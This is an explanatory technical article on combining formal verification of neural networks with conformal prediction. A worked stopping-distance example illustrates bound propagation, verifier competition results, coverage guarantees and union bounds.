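# Combining formal verification with conformal prediction

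## What a proof about a neural network establishes and leaves open

Formal verification and conformal prediction both provide guarantees about machine-learning models. Formal verification proves that a particular model's outputs obey a written rule on every input in a stated region, including untested inputs. Conformal prediction compares a model's earlier predictions with the actual outcomes and uses the errors to build intervals, or sets of labels, that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Researchers combine the two because the proof doesn't compare the model's outputs with true answers, and the conformal intervals and label sets sometimes miss the true answer.

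Suppose an engineer proves that a network never predicts a stopping distance above 20 metres for a certain range of speeds and road conditions. Even if the proof is correct, the car could still need 26 metres to stop, because the proof limits the network's prediction, not the actual stopping distance. The engineer must therefore establish more before using the prediction to decide when to brake. What else is needed depends on what the proof covers, and so on how a computer can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs at once.

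### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a fixed nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Here is a very small one, with two inputs and two ReLU units:

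f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

In this example, x₂ is a car's speed and x₁ is the wetness of the road, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the output is the predicted stopping distance in tens of metres. The input region is the set of inputs over which the proof must hold, here the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. A specification is a precise statement of what the model must do on that region. This network has two specifications, "the output is at most 2" and "the output is at least 0", the second because a stopping distance can't be negative.

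A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model satisfies a specification on every input in a given region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the task as a search. Given a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, the verifier looks for a permitted input that produces an unsafe output. Any such input is a counterexample. If none exists, the specification holds throughout the region, and this guarantee is deterministic rather than probabilistic.

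A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one settles every property it receives if it has enough time. Practical tools can also answer "unknown", which lets them stay sound while giving up on hard cases. Not every tool is sound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which one tool, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs. Its developer describes its "property holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the sample may miss the worst input.

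### From intervals to case splits

Interval bound propagation, the simplest sound method, passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. On the unit square, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 2 − 0, so the output lies in [−1, 2].

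This proves that the output is at most 2, but not that it is at least 0, although both are true. An output of −1 is impossible because it would require the sum to be 0, which forces x₁ = 0, and the difference to be 1, which forces x₁ = 1. Interval arithmetic can't rule it out because it doesn't account for the two units sharing their inputs.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of it. The method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting formulas, rather than bare numbers, back to the inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a unit whose input z can range from a negative value ℓ to a positive value u:

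αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1

In the example the sum is never negative, so its ReLU does nothing and needs no approximation. The difference has ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so its ReLU is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this into f gives

f(x₁, x₂) ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2,

which is smallest at (0, 0), where it equals −0.5. The upper bound is still 2. This is the core of CROWN, the method behind a family of verifiers. In a deep network it starts from the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain, at a cost that Li and colleagues compare to one backward pass of ordinary training. The variant α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to tighten the result. Here that cannot help, because the troublesome lower bound uses the upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

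Splitting the square into two cases gives the exact range. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the difference unit passes its input through and f equals 2x₂. Where x₁ < x₂, that unit outputs zero and f equals x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative on the square, so "at least 0" holds, and the exact range is [0, 2]. Branch and bound automates this by computing bounds, splitting wherever they are inconclusive, and repeating on each piece. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines such splits with linear bounds, using its β-CROWN component to include the split conditions in the bound calculation. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

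The choice of what to split matters. Li and colleagues mostly split the input region into smaller boxes, which suits control problems with few inputs. In the example, the linear bound for the box of side h in the corner at (0, 0) is −h/2, so six halvings of each side prove that the output is at least −0.01. No number of halvings proves that it is at least 0, because the true minimum is exactly 0. Proofs that a controller settles at its resting point have the same difficulty, and Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there.

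Exact solvers start from the case distinction. A mixed-integer program gives each undecided unit a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For the difference unit, with input z and output y, the inequalities y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ d and y ≤ z + 1 − d are enough. Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers try one of the two cases and backtrack if it leads to a contradiction.

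| Method | Range found for f | "At most 2" | "At least 0" | Cost on larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | [−1, 2] | proved | unknown | close to running the network |
| Linear bound propagation (CROWN) | [−0.5, 2] | proved | unknown | close to a backward training pass, once the inner ranges are available |
| Branch and bound on ReLU units | [0, 2] | proved | proved | exponential in the worst case, but runs well in parallel |
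| SMT or mixed-integer solver | [0, 2] | proved | proved | exponential in the worst case, with little gain from graphics processors |

The exponential entries reflect the difficulty of the problem itself. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a single verification query is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates why by encoding logical formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that finding a counterexample amounts to solving the formula.

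Completeness can therefore be of little use under a time limit. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compares exact and approximate analyses on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. On 20 instances of one property, the exact method proved 8, refuted 3 and hit its 15-minute limit on the other 9. The approximate method proved 10, refuted 3 and answered "unknown" on 7, averaging under a second per instance. For this reason, α,β-CROWN usually works in stages. It searches for a counterexample using gradients, then computes linear bounds in a single pass, and branches only if both fail.

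A verifier that returns only yes or no can also be used to bound a function's minimum. Bassan and colleagues check whether the function stays above some value m, then raise m if it does and lower m if it doesn't. Each check narrows the interval that contains the true minimum. Safety proofs for moving systems rely on reachable sets, the simplest of which is an interval guaranteed to contain all of a model's outputs.

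### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The July 2026 competition is the best public measure of what neural network verifiers can do. Thirteen tools took part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported eight teams the year before. The main track held 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the penalty for a wrong answer was fifteen times the reward for a right one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using an AI coding agent, Claude Code, settled 3,108. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, which had a time limit of about two minutes each.

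The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 instances, for changes of at most one brightness level per pixel. The comparison with VGG16 is rough because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy instances. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result warrants caution because the designers had also removed most instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof could pass unnoticed, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. The tools proved none of the 45 instances on traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly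 restricted to +1 and −1, and found counterexamples for up to 36.

Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, are hard to verify because of their attention layers. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both vary with the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe such a product as a saddle-shaped surface, which a flat plane can fit closely on only one side. Attention then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into weights summing to one, so every weight depends on every score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the exact minimum and maximum of this step when each score has its own interval. On a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, their method raised the share of correctly classified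 images that could be verified from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and smaller changes of 0.02, the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9%.

Liu and colleagues call transformer verification "at a very early stage", and their own tests cover sentiment classifiers up to the size of TinyBERT, a compressed language model. NNV3 handles neither attention nor models that generate text one token at a time. Verification has probably reached no further than GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks of GPT-2's next-token predictions under very small changes, of about 0.002, to its internal representation of the input. The method certified 40% of cases at that radius after its developers doubled the computed error term. With a multiplier of 1.5, it had certified 54%, but some of those certificates were false. The developers chose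 the multiplier by testing, so the result is not a proof in the sense used here.

The specification language also limits what can be proved. Until 2026, the competition's standard language could not compare two runs of the same network, so it could not express a rule such as "the predicted distance never falls as speed rises." It also had no trigonometric functions, so the designers of a power-grid benchmark built the physical constraints into the network. A new version of the language handles nonlinear operations and several networks at once. Its first uses include 50 monotonicity rules for ACAS Xu, and five tools each refuted all or nearly all of them.

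### Where the proof stops

The theorem is about a mathematical function, and the code running in a car may compute a slightly different one. In the example, suppose compression rounds the weight on x₁ in the sum unit from 1 to 0.99. At (1, 0) the output becomes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, a negative stopping distance that the proof had ruled out. A verifier can include rounded weights in the region it checks, as NNV3 does. For rounding errors typical of 8-bit storage in one layer of a digit classifier, NNV3 proved 69 of 100 classifications safe, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It does not yet model the low-precision arithmetic that compressed networks also use.

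Many verifiers prove results about exact real arithmetic, but computers round at every step. The competition organisers now run each claimed counterexample on one fixed software version, and they acknowledge that the verdict in cases extremely close to the limit depends on the implementation. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 main track, the organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN, for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

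Sometimes the verified model was never meant for use. The transformer benchmark reduces the number of layers and replaces one type of normalisation with another, and the competition's object detector has a much smaller core than the original.

A proof also covers only the inputs in its region. On a fully wet road, the example network outputs 2.2 for a speed reading of 1.2, and −1 if a faulty sensor reports a speed of −0.5. Neither output contradicts the theorem, because both inputs are outside the region. Regions used in practice can be tiny. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

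A proof also leaves open whether the rule was well chosen. A network that always outputs zero satisfies both specifications of the example, but using it to guide braking would be disastrous. Likewise, an image classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust to changes in the pixels. Rules about meaning take even more judgement to translate into mathematics. One language benchmark turns a sentence and its paraphrases into points, draws the smallest box around them, and requires the same classification throughout the box. Much of that box may not correspond to any sentence, and the proof does not cover the language model that turns sentences into points.

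Even with faithful code, a suitable region and a sensible rule, the proof does not use the real stopping distance. The verifier uses only the weights, the region and the specification. If new tyres halved every car's stopping distance, or worn ones doubled it, the proof would still be valid. A proof of "at most 2" bounds the prediction, but it bounds the prediction's error only if someone also establishes how the two are related.

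Certified accuracy links proofs to true labels, but only for the images in a test set. It is the share of those images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no change within a given radius alters the network's answer. For one network in the competition, trained to recognise small colour photographs, ordinary accuracy is 57% and certified accuracy is 35% at a radius of eight brightness levels. The certified figure depends on the assumption that such small changes leave the correct label the same, and for new photographs it is only an estimate.

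A guarantee about the next stop on a real road therefore needs measured stops and a rule that turns the network's errors on past stops into a margin of error for the next one. Conformal prediction is such a rule. It puts an interval around the network's output that contains the true distance with a stated probability, called the coverage.

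## How conformal prediction produces intervals with a stated coverage rate

Suppose the engineer brakes 19 times in varied conditions and compares each measured stopping distance with the network's prediction. The worst prediction is off by 4.2 metres, and most are off by less than 2. The next prediction will probably be off by a similar amount. Conformal prediction puts a number on that probability, without requiring a theory of brakes or tyres or any knowledge of the network's internals.

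Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) traces its roots to Vovk's teacher Andrey Kolmogorov, who studied what makes a finite sequence look random. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version.

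### From past errors to an interval

The engineer first chooses a miscoverage rate α, the largest acceptable probability that the interval misses the true answer. Here α is 0.1, for coverage of at least 90%. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Hold out a calibration set of n examples with known answers, none of them used to train the network.
2. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that grows as the true answer fits the prediction worse. For a distance, the simplest score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
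3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no larger than the threshold.

With 19 stops, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest error is 0.30, in tens of metres. A prediction of 1.0 then becomes the interval [0.7, 1.3], or 7 to 13 metres. A prediction of 0.1 becomes [−0.2, 0.4], which the engineer can cut to [0, 0.4] without losing coverage, because no stopping distance is negative.

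The guarantee fails without the "+1" in step 3. With ten calibration stops, a margin equal to the ninth smallest error covers 90% of those ten, but it covers a new stop with probability only 9/11, about 82%. With the "+1", the formula selects the tenth smallest error, which raises that probability to 10/11, about 91%.

### Why the coverage holds

Those fractions come from ranking the errors. The new stop's error is still unknown, but if nothing distinguishes that stop from the 19 calibration stops, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error exactly when it takes one of the first 18 places, which has probability 18/20.

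If no two scores are equal, the new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, which adds less than one, this coverage probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, it lies between 90% and 90.1%.

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. If a crude sensor recorded every error as 3 metres, the interval would cover every stop rather than the 90% requested. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) adds the probability of a tie to the upper bound. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties, so the original upper bound holds.

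The 90% guarantee does not depend on how accurately the network predicts. A network that predicted 10 metres for every stop would have the same guarantee, but with a much wider interval.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) presents the procedure as a statistical test applied to each possible answer. For the stop with a prediction of 10 metres, a candidate of 13.5 metres would have a score of 0.35. Only one calibration error, 0.42, is at least that large. Counting the candidate itself, 2 of the 20 scores are this large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. The rule keeps candidates with a p-value above α, so 13.5 metres is excluded. A candidate of 13 metres has a p-value of 3/20 and is kept.

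### What "nothing distinguishes the new stop" requires

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but independence isn't necessary. If the engineer picks 20 stops at random from a car's logbook, without repeats, the stops are exchangeable even though each pick changes which stops remain for the next.

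Stops logged in their original order are not exchangeable. Later stops tend to be longer because the brake pads wear down, so the twentieth is more likely than the first to have the largest error. Exchangeability also fails when the calibration data come from summer driving and the predictions are made in winter, or when an adversary chooses the next input to fool the network.

Some violations come from how the engineer uses the data. A network usually fits the stops it trained on better than new ones, so a margin computed from its errors on training stops is too small. A less obvious mistake is to compare two networks on the calibration set, keep the better one and compute its margin from the same stops. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this loses the guarantee, because the chosen network's errors may be small partly by luck on those particular stops. Choosing the network on other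 data avoids this problem.

The original method, full conformal prediction, needs no held-out set. For each candidate answer, it adds the new input with that answer to the data, retrains the model and checks whether the candidate's score is unusual compared with the others. This uses the data more efficiently but requires a training run for every candidate. It is also hard to combine with formal verification, because each run produces new weights and a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to them. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because it leaves the verified network unchanged.

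### Scores for labels and for uneven errors

Using the absolute error as the score gives every interval the same width. A margin of 3 metres is generous at walking pace but may be far too small on a wet motorway. A different score can let the width vary with the conditions. The rank argument works for any score fixed before calibration, so the choice of score affects the size and shape of the prediction set but not its marginal coverage.

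One option divides the error by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty, so that the interval widens where that estimate is high. Another is conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learns two estimates instead of one. The true distance should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time and exceed the high estimate 5% of the time. Training achieves this by penalizing errors in one direction more than in the other. For the high estimate, guessing a metre too low is penalized 19 times as much as guessing a metre too high.

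These estimates can be wrong, so the method calibrates them. With low estimate L(x) and high estimate H(x), the score is

s(x, y) = max(L(x) − y, y − H(x)),

which is positive when the true distance lies outside the two estimates and negative when it lies strictly between them. If the threshold q comes out at 0.1, the interval is [L(x) − 0.1, H(x) + 0.1]. A dry road with estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 gets [0.8, 1.2], and a wet one with estimates of 1.2 and 2.0 gets [1.1, 2.1]. If the original estimates were too cautious, q is negative and both intervals shrink.

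For classification, the simplest score is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label. Suppose a camera network labels the road dry, wet or icy, and calibration gives a threshold of 0.7. The prediction set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for dry, 0.35 for wet and 0.10 for icy gets the set {dry, wet}, while an image with 0.97 for dry gets {dry}. With a threshold of 0.4, the first image would get an empty set, which cannot contain the true label.

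According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce the imbalance by using all the probabilities. Their score is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, so in the first image "wet" scores 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90. The set contains the labels whose running total is within the threshold, and practical versions add one more label so the set is never empty.

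Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods valid for every exchangeable distribution, the most efficient is a conformal predictor whose score is the inverse of the true probability density of the answer given the input. Nobody knows that density in practice, but a more accurate model can approximate it more closely. A score of pure noise still gives 90% coverage, but its prediction sets consist of random labels.

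### The coverage of one particular calibration set

The 90% in the example is an average over both the 19 stops the engineer happened to record and the stop that comes next. This average is called marginal coverage. But the engineer records the 19 stops only once, which fixes the margin at 3 metres. That margin covers a fixed share of future stops, which may be more or less than 90%. This share is the coverage given the calibration set, or calibration-conditional coverage.

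If the stops are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the share of stops that the margin covers follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee this. Each calibration error can be replaced by the fraction of all possible errors that are no larger, and these fractions are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the errors. The share covered is the k-th smallest of n such fractions, and the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers has this Beta distribution.

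For 19 stops the distribution is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90%. The coverage falls below 80% when at least 18 of the 19 recorded errors happen to come from the smallest 80% of all possible errors. The probability of that is

19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.083.

So the engineer's "90%" margin has about an 8.3% chance of covering fewer than 80% of future stops and about a 42% chance of covering fewer than 90%.

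More calibration data narrows the spread in true coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically keeps true coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. The engineer can also use a higher-ranked error as the margin to guard against an unlucky calibration set. With 29 stops and the largest error as the margin, the chance that coverage is below 90% is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. This stronger guarantee involves two probabilities, one for an unlucky calibration set and one for a miss on the next stop.

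Full conformal prediction offers no such protection in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a counterexample, a score for which, with probability close to α, the data produce prediction sets that miss almost every future answer. The score is artificial, and they expect ordinary scores to behave better.

### How many examples a small miss rate needs

Step 3 can ask for a score that doesn't exist. With eight stops and α = 0.1, k is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, and there is no ninth error. The threshold is then infinite, and the "interval" contains every possible distance. It is valid and useless. A finite interval requires k ≤ n, which rearranges to

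n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A target miss rate of 10% requires at least 9 examples, 1% requires 99, and one in a million requires 999,999. With these minimum numbers, the margin equals the largest error among the examples. The table gives the chance that the true miss rate is more than twice the target, assuming independent examples and no ties.

| Target miss rate α | Calibration examples n | Rank k | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2α |
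|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 (largest) | 13.4% |
| 10% | 19 | 18 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 99 | 90 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 (largest) | 13.5% |
| 1% | 999 | 990 | 0.5% |
| one in a million | 999,999 | 999,999 (largest) | 13.5% |

A better network doesn't reduce the number of recorded stops required. It shrinks the errors and therefore the margin, but the rank argument depends on how many errors were recorded. This is a severe limit for very rare failures. Even after 999,999 recorded stops, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above one in a million, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million stops. With fewer than 999,999 stops, an engineer can get a finite margin for that rate only by making an assumption about the distribution of large errors, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

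### What a coverage rate leaves out

The 90% applies to one stop at a time. If the stops are independent, the engineer's margin has only about a 42% chance of covering all of the next ten. This is slightly higher than the chance of ten independent 90% events all happening, because all ten stops share one margin, and a generous margin makes every stop more likely to be covered.

Coverage also doesn't guarantee that an interval is useful. A poor network might yield an interval from 0 to 80 metres, which would contain the true distance at the stated rate but wouldn't help with braking. The upper bound on coverage doesn't prevent this, because it limits how often the interval is right, not its width.

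Coverage also does not measure how severe a miss is. A car that stops 10 centimetres beyond the interval and one that stops 30 metres beyond it each count as one miss. Conformal risk control, a generalization described by Angelopoulos and Bates, replaces the count of misses with a loss that reflects their severity. The loss must have a maximum B and must never rise as the prediction set grows. The method uses the smallest margin for which the average loss on the calibration set is at most α − (B − α)/n, where α now stands for the largest acceptable expected loss.

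The engineer could define the loss as the distance by which the car overshoots the interval, capped at 20 metres, and ask for an expected loss of at most 1 metre. In metres, B is then 20 and α is 1. With 19 recorded stops, the formula gives 1 − 19/19 = 0, so the margin must be large enough that no recorded stop overshoots. With 190 stops, it gives 1 − 19/190 = 0.9, so an average loss of up to 0.9 metres is acceptable. The guarantee still covers only the average loss, and the cap counts a 50-metre overshoot as 20 metres.

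The most serious limitation of the coverage guarantee is that the misses can be concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose 90% of stops are on dry roads and 10% on ice, and the intervals cover every dry stop and no icy one. The marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but the interval is always wrong on ice, where the driver most needs it. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an example from drug discovery, where intervals for how strongly compounds bind to a target can have the right coverage overall and still be too narrow for the most promising compounds.

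### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

Ideally, the engineer would have 90% coverage at every combination of speed and road, which is called input-conditional coverage. Gibbs and colleagues describe three goals that can't all be met: no assumptions about the data, validity with a finite sample, and the stated coverage at every input. Vovk, and later Barber and colleagues, had already proved this impossibility.

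The proof adds a rare exception to the distribution that the data are unlikely to reveal. Suppose some method achieves 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. We pick one exact combination of speed and wetness, and an absurd stopping distance for it, say 500 metres. We then alter the real distribution slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, a stop occurs at exactly that combination and takes 500 metres. Speed and wetness vary continuously, so ordinary stops practically never hit the combination exactly. This means that under the altered distribution a stop there always takes 500 metres, and the method's set for that input must include 500 metres with a probability of at least 90%.

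But the probability that 19 recorded stops include the strange one is at most 19ε. As ε shrinks, the data from the two worlds become indistinguishable, so the method must also include 500 metres at least 90% of the time in the real world. The same reasoning applies to 5,000 metres and to any other distance, at any input. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that the interval must have infinite length at least 90% of the time. A method that ignored the data and returned "any distance" nine times out of ten, and the empty set otherwise, would do as well.

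This also holds for well-behaved data, because a method that allows for every possible exception must do so even where there are none. Assumptions about the data remove the obstacle, but the guarantee then depends on their being true. For example, if the average stopping distance is a linear function of the inputs and the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread, the standard textbook interval has exact coverage at every input.

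### Partial remedies

Coverage is still achievable without assumptions for groups large enough to appear in the data. The engineer can sort the calibration stops into dry and wet and compute a separate threshold for each. Each group then has its own coverage guarantee but needs its own examples. If 14 of the 19 stops were on dry roads and 5 on wet ones, the dry threshold is the largest dry error, and the wet threshold is infinite because 5 stops are fewer than the minimum of 9.

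The method can also use a separate threshold for each label. For example, a hospital may want 95% coverage both for patients who have cancer and for those who don't. A new patient's true label is unknown, so the method tests each possible label against the threshold computed from past cases with that label. A label with too few past cases goes into every prediction set. The general form, Mondrian conformal prediction, allows any fixed division of the examples by input, label or both, provided the groups don't overlap.

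Real groups often do overlap: a stop can be on a wet road, downhill and at night. The method of Gibbs and colleagues covers any finite collection of groups chosen in advance, overlapping or not. For independent examples from one distribution, the coverage in each group is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n+1) × the group's share of all inputs).

With 999 examples, ten groups and α = 0.1, a group that makes up 20% of inputs has coverage between 90% and 95%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit on coverage exceeds 100%, so the group's intervals may be much wider than necessary. A randomized version of the method achieves exactly 90% coverage in every group.

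To cover groups that nobody thought of in advance, one can require 90% coverage in every region that contains at least 5% of inputs. A crude way is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a miss rate of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such region, they would make up at most a tenth of its cases. This takes at least 199 calibration examples and produces wide intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when inputs vary continuously and the score is already a good one, no method with this guarantee can produce much narrower intervals than the crude approach or a randomized variant of it.

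Other methods, such as conformalized quantile regression, aim for the target coverage at each input but don't guarantee it. Under suitable conditions, the coverage of conformalized quantile regression at individual inputs approaches the target as the data grow, and its marginal guarantee holds at any sample size. To check coverage in a given case, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend computing it separately for each known group in a new set of examples and reporting the lowest figure. They also suggest grouping the examples by the size of their prediction sets, which requires no list of groups. If the narrowest intervals cover only 70% of their stops, the network is overconfident on the inputs where it predicts the least uncertainty.

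## How the two guarantees combine logically

Good coverage doesn't imply that a network obeys its specification, and the converse also fails, even when the network has been proven to obey it.

The network that always outputs zero satisfies both specifications of the running example. Suppose the engineer puts an uncalibrated margin of 3 metres around its predictions. If every real stop takes more than 3 metres, the interval never contains the true distance, so a fully verified model has zero coverage. Calibrating the margin would restore the coverage, which the proof alone doesn't provide.

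For the other direction, we can add a narrow spike to the example network, so that it outputs −5 near one particular combination of speed and wetness. This takes only a few extra ReLU units. If one stop in a million falls inside the spike, the 19 recorded stops still give 90% coverage, and the margin will almost certainly stay at 3 metres. But the specification "the output is at least 0" is now false. Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee anything about a single rare input or, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out, about inputs outside the range of the calibration data. A complete verifier would find the spike given enough time, because its search doesn't depend on how often an input occurs.

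### Three ways to join them

The simplest way to combine the guarantees is to obtain each one separately for the same network. The engineer proves a specification about the network, calibrates an interval around its predictions, and adds up the chances of failure. Neither the proof nor the calibration changes the network, so both guarantees remain valid.

A verifier can also help compute the nonconformity score. The method compares a candidate answer with the range of predictions that the verifier computes for all inputs close to the observed one, rather than with a single prediction. This can preserve coverage when an adversary changes the input slightly. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead uses CROWN to bound how far such changes can lower the coverage of ordinary prediction sets.

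A conformal bound can be a premise in a proof. An engineer might prove that a car avoids an obstacle if its distance sensor is wrong by at most 3 metres, and use conformal prediction to show that the error stays within that limit with 90% probability.

| Way of joining | What the verifier or proof establishes | What holds with a stated probability | Assumptions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | the specification, for every input in the region | the input is in the region and the set contains the true answer | exchangeable data, and a sound limit on how often inputs leave the region |
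| Verifier inside the score | the range of scores for all inputs within the perturbation radius | the set contains the true answer despite such a change | exchangeable data before the change, and no change beyond the radius |
| Conformal bound as a premise | "if the error is within the margin, the system is safe" | the error is within the margin | calibration data that match the situations in the proof |

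### The joint probability

The engineer has already proved that the example network's output lies between 0 and 2 in the verified region. At the next stop, the readings may fall outside that region, with a probability of at most β, or the interval may miss the true distance, with a probability of at most α. If neither happens, the proof ensures that the specification holds, and the interval contains the true distance. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so

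P(specification holds and interval covers) ≥ 1 − α − β.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the joint probability is at least 0.88.

This bound holds even if the failures are dependent, which matters because unusual readings and large errors may well occur together. It is also close to the true probability here. If the two failure probabilities are exactly 0.1 and 0.02, the chance that neither occurs is between 0.88, when the failures never coincide, and 0.90, when every reading outside the region also leads to a miss. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.882.

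The bound stays at 0.88 even if fifty rules are proved on the same region, because they all hold whenever the input is inside it. Each added probabilistic statement lowers the bound, because it has its own chance of failing. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives the general formula, that the probability of all the statements holding together is at least one minus the sum of their failure probabilities. For ten intervals with 90% coverage each, that lower bound is zero.

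The proof doesn't provide β, so the engineer has to estimate it. This takes only readings of speed and wetness, which are easier to collect than measured stops. If 149 independent readings all fall inside a region chosen beforehand, the engineer can be 95% confident that β is below 2%, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049. The remaining 5% is an additional chance of error that the figure of 0.88 does not include.

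The car can also check its readings and hand control to the driver when they fall outside the region. The specification then holds at every stop the car still handles, but the coverage among those stops may be slightly below 90%. In the worst case, all the misses occur inside the region and make up 10.2% (0.1/0.98) of the stops there.

Together, the two guarantees limit the real stopping distance. The network outputs at most 2 in the region and the margin is 0.3, so the car stops within 23 metres with probability at least 0.88. But the engineer could find such a limit without a network, since the 18th shortest of 19 recorded stops is a 90% upper limit for the next one. The proof is more useful for the software that receives the predictions, because that software might malfunction if it received a negative distance.

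### Constraints on outputs and constraints on the truth

A proved output range does not justify shortening a prediction interval, because the proof limits the network's prediction, while the interval is meant to contain the car's real stopping distance. For example, a prediction of 1.9 with a margin of 0.3 gives [1.6, 2.2], or 16 to 22 metres. The verifier has proved that the output never exceeds 2, but stops with this prediction may still take 21 metres. Cutting the interval to [1.6, 2] would then exclude the real distance every time, although the original interval contains it.

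Cutting a prediction interval down to the values that satisfy a constraint doesn't change its coverage if the true answer always satisfies the constraint, because the cut never removes the true answer. The engineer could cut [−0.2, 0.4] at zero because a true distance can't be negative. The network's proved minimum is also zero, but the cut would be safe without that proof. If the true answer breaks the constraint with probability at most γ, the union bound still gives coverage of at least 1 − α − γ.

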